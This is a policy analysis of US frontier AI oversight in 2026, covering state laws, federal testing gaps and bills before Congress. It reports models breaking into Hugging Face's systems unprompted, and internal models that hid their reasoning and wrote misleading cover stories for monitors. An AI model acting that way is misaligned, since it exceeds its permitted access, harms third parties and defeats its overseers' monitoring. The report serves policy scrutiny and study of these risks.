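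Both decisions drew criticism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use a new model, without a law or a process. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not already present. The government has better access to classified evidence than Stamos does, but it did not publish a test result that would address his finding.

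In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. This was again a request, and it concerned whether a foreign institute could see a model before American officials did, so it does not prove that a company needed permission to sell the model to Americans.

Since August, companies in the framework could include up to 30 days of federal testing in their launch schedules. An outsider would then see no delay, even if a company had postponed its launch until officials were satisfied. The June cases became public because Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using and OpenAI announced its restrictions. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether waiting for approval has become routine without the framework's terms or a company's account of when it submitted a model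 and what officials said.

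## What do California's and New York's laws require of frontier developers?

Federal testing remains voluntary, but California and New York require the companies that build the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Neither state requires them to submit a model for government testing or hire an outside auditor. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

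California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the original text with wording taken largely from California's law.

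### Which companies and which dangers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same thresholds.

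Large developers bear most of the duties. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have to publish a short report at release and report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for neglecting these duties.

Both laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a criminal planned with a model's help but directed personally seems to fall outside this definition.

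### What a large developer must publish

The main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it applies, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

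When the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The company may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify each type of redaction and keep the full text for five years.

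SB 53 lets each company choose its own danger thresholds and tests, even lenient ones. The company can then face a fine for breaking its own rules or making misleading statements about them. Anthropic supported the bill because it would turn existing voluntary practices into legal duties, and warned that competition might otherwise tempt companies to weaken their safety programmes. SB 53 still allows a company to weaken its framework, provided it does so publicly.

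### Where the two laws differ

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same basic duties as California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a dedicated supervisor.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
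| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes, for some employees | No |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If a company discovers a critical safety incident at noon on 1 March 2027 and nobody is in imminent danger, it must report the incident to New York by noon on 4 March and to California by 16 March. New York's reporting period can also start before the company is certain that an incident has occurred, once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has.

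Both deadlines use the same definition of a reportable incident, and few events would meet it. An incident is reportable only if stolen weights or loss of control caused death or injury, a catastrophic risk caused harm, or a model deceived its developer to get around controls. The deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the break-in might therefore not be reportable if the model hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer.

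Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule, which New York's office must approve. Officials could learn from these summaries about a model's risks months before its release, although they see only the company's summary of its own work.

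SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. As a result, SB 53 does not protect outside red-teamers, who may be the first to find a serious fault.

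New York's office has no counterpart in California. A large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the Act does not make filing depend on a model's safety. The department also has broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so companies may eventually have to report more than the Act lists.

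### Why neither law requires tests or audits

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act directs officials to test a model or gives them an express right to do so. Both require a company's framework to describe how it uses outside assessors, but neither sets a minimum amount of outside assessment, so a company could disclose in its transparency report that no outsider had examined the model.

Earlier drafts of these laws would have required more of developers. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the changes in California, starting with SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. That bill would have required outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, and risk assessments before release. It would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the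 largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which emphasised independent evaluation. SB 53 originally followed this advice by requiring audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025. The committee's analysis says they did so "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made assessments of internal use confidential and excluded contractors from whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

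Business groups still found the result too strict. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the smallest that counts as large, that fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with an EU maximum of at least 3%.

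New York's legislature passed a bill with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final Act has much lower fines and omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Hochul had said that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That criticism explains why she wanted clearer wording, but not why she wanted smaller fines. Her amendments also brought the Act closer to California's law, whose audit requirement had already been removed.

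### Illinois brings audits back

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and safety framework requirements begin a year later. The attorney general can seek the same maximum penalties as in New York.

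The auditor must be independent, suitably experienced and given access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). A compliance audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it need not include a new test of the model. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass.

DLA Piper found no other American AI law with an audit requirement as of 22 July. Virginia's SB 384 requires officials to study a system of "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check developers, but does not license any.

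### Little public evidence of enforcement

California began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It is unclear whether the case will rest on SB 53. Even if the break-in was not a reportable incident, OpenAI could have violated the law by failing to follow its own framework or by misleading the public about it. The state can subpoena evidence after something goes wrong, but it has no routine right to test models.

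No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. Outsiders cannot count incident reports or summaries of internal risk, because the law exempts both from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that combines and anonymises incident details. New York's first such report is due a year later.

Published frameworks and transparency reports are easier to check, but an outsider can't tell from them whether a company did what it described. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) views the law more favourably, as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy,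 but also concludes that California needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

### Washington's challenge to state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to take control of AI regulation from the states. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted that Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later. Illinois followed in July.

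An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration would have to persuade a court to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it. In court, the administration could invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much states can burden interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that proposals in California and New York risked imposing costs on the rest of the country that far outweighed their local benefits. They want states to punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave regulation of the national market to Congress.

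They were writing in early September 2025, before legislators narrowed both laws. The final RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which MultiState thinks may help it survive a legal challenge. In practice, this limit excludes few frontier models, because developers sell them nationwide. A more persuasive defence is that the remaining duties are mostly to publish and report, which costs a large company relatively little.

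### One standard or fifty

Only three states, including California and New York, have enacted frontier laws of this type, and their requirements are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers them a de facto national standard. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer objected to California and New York setting policy for everyone else. He also told Congress that a patchwork of rules would handicap America in its race with China, and that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country. That total covers AI bills of every kind.

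A developer can probably use much the same framework and transparency report in all three states. California and New York can also let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. But the laws may diverge. Illinois has already added audits, New York can write further rules, and each new state law could add another deadline or definition. Companies may then follow the strictest version everywhere, which would give one state the national influence that Thierer objects to.

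Supporters of state laws reply that states have little choice because Congress has not acted. Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Anthropic also preferred a federal law but supported SB 53 because AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. Some support also comes from the political right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

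## Where are the gaps in United States federal oversight?

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two of Anthropic's models offline and persuaded OpenAI to restrict one of its own, even though there was no federal law on the safety of AI models. Officials can evidently intervene when they are determined to, but they have no general right to test a model, and most of what they learn about one depends on what its developer chooses to show them.

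### Borrowed powers

No federal statute lets an agency demand a frontier model for testing or keep one off the market because it is unsafe. The June executive order could not fill that gap because, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, it invokes no statute, and the president could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory without one. If the 30 days of government access ran out while officials and the developer still disagreed about a danger, a scenario raised in the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the developer could, on paper, go ahead.

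Some older powers could fill part of the gap. The Defense Production Act, which helps the president secure supplies for national defence, also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 order used this power to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could use the power again for as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. The government would receive reports, but not access to a model. The Act also lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', and a determined administration might stretch that to cover delivery of a model. The Act is poorly suited to stopping a release because its purpose is to increase supply.

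Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June, have had more effect. But they restrict only foreigners' access, so a company that could reliably check its users' nationality might keep selling to Americans. They also give officials no right to test the models. According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards, before the government's classified tests could have begun.

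The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The threat behind the emergency must come largely from abroad, so the Act would be hard to apply to an American company selling an unsafe model to Americans.

Finally, the government can make testing a condition of buying a model, but this binds only companies that want the contract. The government has also tried to use purchasing as a punishment. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

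The administration says it has deliberately chosen not to require developers to submit their models. That may matter little when a company cooperates, but it would matter a great deal if a developer refused to submit a dangerous model. Officials also face too little restraint on the powers they do use. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the government had no public rules for it. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models get approval.

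### Dangers other than hacking

The June order covers only models with advanced hacking skills. CAISI can test for biological dangers under its agreements with developers, and companies are asked to monitor those dangers under the September accord, but neither the agreements nor the accord is binding.

Starting with hacking makes sense because Anthropic's Mythos models had shown that the danger was immediate, and early access gives defenders time to repair their software. Early access would not offer the same protection in biology, because nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in 30 days. A biological test would therefore need to come with a way to hold a model back or prove that its safeguards work. The British uplift study on virus recovery suggests that this gap is already serious.

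Federal law deals with models that escape human control mainly through prosecution after the event. Section 4 of the White House order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns companies that they could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if their AI agents exceed authorised access. But the Act's main offences require a person to act knowingly or intentionally. Prosecutors would struggle to apply them to break-ins like those disclosed in July, which the models carried out without instructions to attack an outside company.

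The risk report due from the president's science advisers may lead to broader tests, but it will not oblige any developer to take one.

### Models that stay inside the company

The June order's 30 days of government access are counted from a model's release date, so the period cannot be calculated for a model that never leaves the company. No federal rule requires the developer to tell the government that such a model exists, although the developer may ask officials to assess it and the accord covers training as well as release.

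This gap may soon cover the most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, and that internal tests had shown these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

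Axios relied on anonymous sources and published no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the models are. The companies' replies do not remove the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might hold back even to its own detriment. It said it had recently delayed training a model and used the time to improve security.

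If companies cancel the release of models they find dangerous, federal officials will be least likely to see the most dangerous models. Those models could still write the company's code, help train later models or break into other people's computers. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. California at least requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

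Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants compulsory incident reporting, backed by power to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The early-warning system planned by the president's Super Intelligence Force could help, but not if a company fails to notice a problem or doesn't report it. This gap looks the most serious because the other federal checks work only on models that officials know about.

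### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its testing framework in August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It complained that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could have them, without outside oversight (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

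The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the identity of the trusted partners and the terms for joining the new cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents.

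The refusal came on 30 October. The Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, and said it could not release even parts of them. It did have to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority;
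- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The first of those messages is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced its restricted preview of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing customers before they had finished the rules. They drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the cyber director's office.

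The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality, the privacy of presidential advice and a law that protects shared cybersecurity information. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds, and the framework was still secret.

Test questions have to stay private, and customer lists may be commercially sensitive. It is harder to see why the government must hide how long testing normally lasts, what follows a bad result, or how a company can challenge a decision. In October, Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique, could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about foreign governments had become a practical one in September, when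 Britain's institute lost its early access to American models.

Secrecy also affects competition, because a start-up cannot prepare for a test if it does not know the terms. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

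### Testers who report to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce Department official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

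In an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), two former officials described a recent request for CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might change or mute its findings to suit the AI industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and the forthcoming risk report. Other people told the AP that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

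The president already had authority over CAISI, because he appoints the secretary of the department it belongs to. The new arrangement still matters because testers now answer more directly to officials who negotiate with the companies. Cairncross's office also approves trusted partners and asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute. An inconvenient test result could upset an agreement that those officials want.

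CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The AP contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers run crash tests, publish the data and set national standards. Nobody has produced evidence that CAISI altered a finding, but while its results stay private, outsiders cannot tell whether political pressure has affected them. That makes the centre's loss of distance from politics more serious.

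### A small centre with a temporary head

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The AP calls the centre "tiny" and reports departures but gives no headcount. Chris Fall resigned as the centre's director after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director.

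The centre has no founding statute either. An administration can rename it, change its priorities or move its staff without asking Congress, and the current administration has done or planned all three. This makes it difficult to plan longer projects, such as building a hard test over several months.

Other agencies have resources, but some are also under strain. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut the staff of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, by a third and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. The Treasury, which helps lead the work under the June order, knows about threats to banks but lacks wider expertise in AI. The National Security Agency has largely escaped steep cuts and probably has the strongest hacking expertise in government, but this would not help much with biology or with a model's hidden tendencies.

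CAISI's small team can do useful work, but it cannot study many models in depth. At least one developer, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Congress could increase the budget more easily than it could close most of the other gaps, but experienced testers would still be hard to hire at government salaries.

### Auditors without a standard

The accord's six signatories have promised to hire auditors, but no public text sets the auditors' qualifications or what they must see. As Stan notes, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

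A company could claim to have kept the promise whether it hired an accounting firm to spend two weeks reading its policies or gave a specialist group months of access to its internal systems, as Anthropic has done with METR. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, sets conditions for evaluators' independence and expertise.

Trump has asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will monitor the results. The Force's chairman is considering an industry body, which could set common rules for auditors. It is too early to call this gap a failure, since no deadline has passed. The companies could narrow the gap themselves by publishing the instructions they give their auditors.

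### What consumer law can reach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already compel evidence from AI companies. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

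The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A company's claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

If a company advertises that an independent auditor checks its safety controls but never lets the auditor see them, the FTC could bring a deception case over the advertisement, even though no law required the audit. So although joining the accord is voluntary, breaking public promises made under it may be illegal. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

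The FTC has no power to routinely review models before release, and it can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. It also has less to act on when a company promises little. The law requires harm to consumers, so it is hard to apply to a model used only inside the company. Anthropic nonetheless said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so the inquiry does put some pressure on the company. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chairman of the Force that oversees the accord. He could use what he learns in one role to strengthen his work in the other, but he may be reluctant to expose failures in a scheme he helps to run.

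### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Many people who accept that these gaps exist would still oppose a licensing law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that the government did not need coercive power because developers were already giving CAISI their models before release. Officials might also use a licence as leverage, approving a model only if its developer changed answers they disliked. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, similarly worries that an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

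Voluntary testing can also change faster than regulation. CAISI and a developer can revise their agreement as soon as both consent, but a federal regulation normally needs a published proposal and a public comment period, and companies can then challenge it in court. Models beat two successive hacking tests from the British institute in 2026, so a test written into a regulation might be obsolete before it took effect.

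Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on releasing and exporting models could also slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Closed models lead open-weight ones at hacking by four to seven months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a 30-day hold on releases would use up about 14% to 25% of that lead, and a 90-day hold about 43% to 75%.

Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition. They can pay for lawyers, secure test facilities and a month's delay out of billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up might run out of money. Just Security reports that an OpenAI executive said the company would push for mandatory evaluations, and argues that making the current arrangement mandatory would further entrench the leading firms.

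These are good reasons to be wary of a licence, but the voluntary system has had the same problems. Officials have already held up releases and approved customers one by one, and large companies have seen rules that smaller ones have not. By 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the scheme as a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. The objections to licensing also apply much less to publishing the framework, funding CAISI properly or requiring companies to report serious incidents, since none of these would let an official block a launch.

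## What would the bills before Congress change?

The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, all from late 2026, would make federal oversight of frontier models compulsory. Congress had passed none of them by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer. None would override stricter state laws. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a company needs approval before every release.

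| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage | Discussion draft, House | Announced 3 December, Senate | Outlined 19 November, House |
| Models covered | Frontier models | The most advanced models | Frontier models; in the July version, outside verification only for very large developers |
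| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Before internal use or release | Before release | Yearly, in the July version |
| Power to block | Commerce secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | No release without approval | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Automated AI research | Regulator can limit its pace and require human oversight | No direct limit | Self-improvement counts as a catastrophic risk, but no direct limit |
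| Stricter state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

### The SAFE AI Act: government staff inside the companies

Don Beyer of Virginia, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would require companies to write safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, with civil penalties for violations, according to the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). An unrelated Senate bill with the same short name, listed in AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026), would ban federal agencies from using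 certain AI models.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it to customers. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, wants to use it at once to write code, and plans to release it in September. The government might first see the model in August under the June executive order, but under the Act evaluators would test it in March, before it wrote any of the company's code. The model would also have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous.

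Hashim and colleagues call the bill the first to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or the "inputs" to their development, and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. These powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

A regulator could limit the inputs to AI research, such as chips, more easily than it could limit how fast models improve. Officials can count the chips a company assigns to research, but they would struggle to measure a model's progress with tests that the best models already pass. However, a chip limit would restrict research less as training became more efficient. If a company may use 40,000 chips for research and its AI finds a way to train models with half the computation, those chips will do the work of 80,000. The regulator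 would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the pace of improvement steady.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim would normally have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Depending on its final wording, the bill could remove that requirement by basing liability on the model's action.

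The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. Congress could start the simpler duties, such as incident reporting, much sooner, though a new regulator would need time to hire evaluators and write standards.

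### MONITOR: a licence for each model

In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a "major AI safety package". The bill would set up a full licensing system in which companies would need approval to release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than officials, would examine the model.

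Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The change would still be substantial, because officials now approve models and customers under a framework they refuse to publish. A statute would make the basic rules public and give companies firmer grounds to challenge decisions against them in court.

Requiring approval before release would not by itself cover models that developers never release. But in September Schiff called "truly independent monitors" inside companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and said a law should require them at every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

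### FRONTIER: private verifiers and few fixed standards

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version in July. Two more members from each party joined them, and the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

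Under the July version, a developer would write its own safety framework, much as California requires. A licensed verification organisation would then judge whether each "very large" developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. The verifier could therefore reject a framework for being too weak, which no official in California can do. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, puts the revenue threshold for "very large" developers at $5 billion.

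Developers would also have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally. The maximum civil penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. But for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a violation would have to last 600 days for the penalty to match the EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue.

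The July bill would also let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend or restrict a model, including one the company used only internally. This went further than the voluntary scheme in the June executive order.

Trahan outlined the revised version on 19 November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and sets a minimum that states may exceed. Obernolte has not joined the new bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

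Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, argued that the same version made little provision for the federal office that would run the system. That would be a serious weakness, because someone in government has to decide which verifiers to license and notice when one becomes careless.

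### Government testers or private verifiers?

Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators cannot write good technical rules for a technology that changes so fast. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing organisations to judge companies' frameworks instead of fixing detailed standards in law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers. But the SAFE AI Act would keep standards flexible without private verifiers, by leaving them to officials who could revise them without a new vote in Congress.

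Private verifiers have a clearer advantage in pay, because they can offer salaries closer to those of AI companies and pass the cost on to the developers they examine. Britain's institute has recruited well despite its lower salaries, so a government can compete, but it has to spend the money. CAISI's whole budget could pay about 40 people, fewer than the 50 needed to place ten evaluators at each of five companies.

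Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem for verifiers that developers choose and pay, because a strict verifier could lose its customer to a more lenient competitor. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said he wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". That would help with common failures, such as chatbots that leak personal data. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years before anything exposed it. The July bill included conflict-of-interest rules, according to PolicyRisk. The regulator could go further by assigning verifiers to companies and paying the verifiers from a levy on the industry.

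Government evaluators do not depend on developers for business, but they answer to political superiors. An administration that wanted to punish or protect a company could pressure the officials testing its models. The administration's dispute with Anthropic and the White House's closer control of CAISI make this a real risk. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its view of what is normal, so they would need to rotate between companies.

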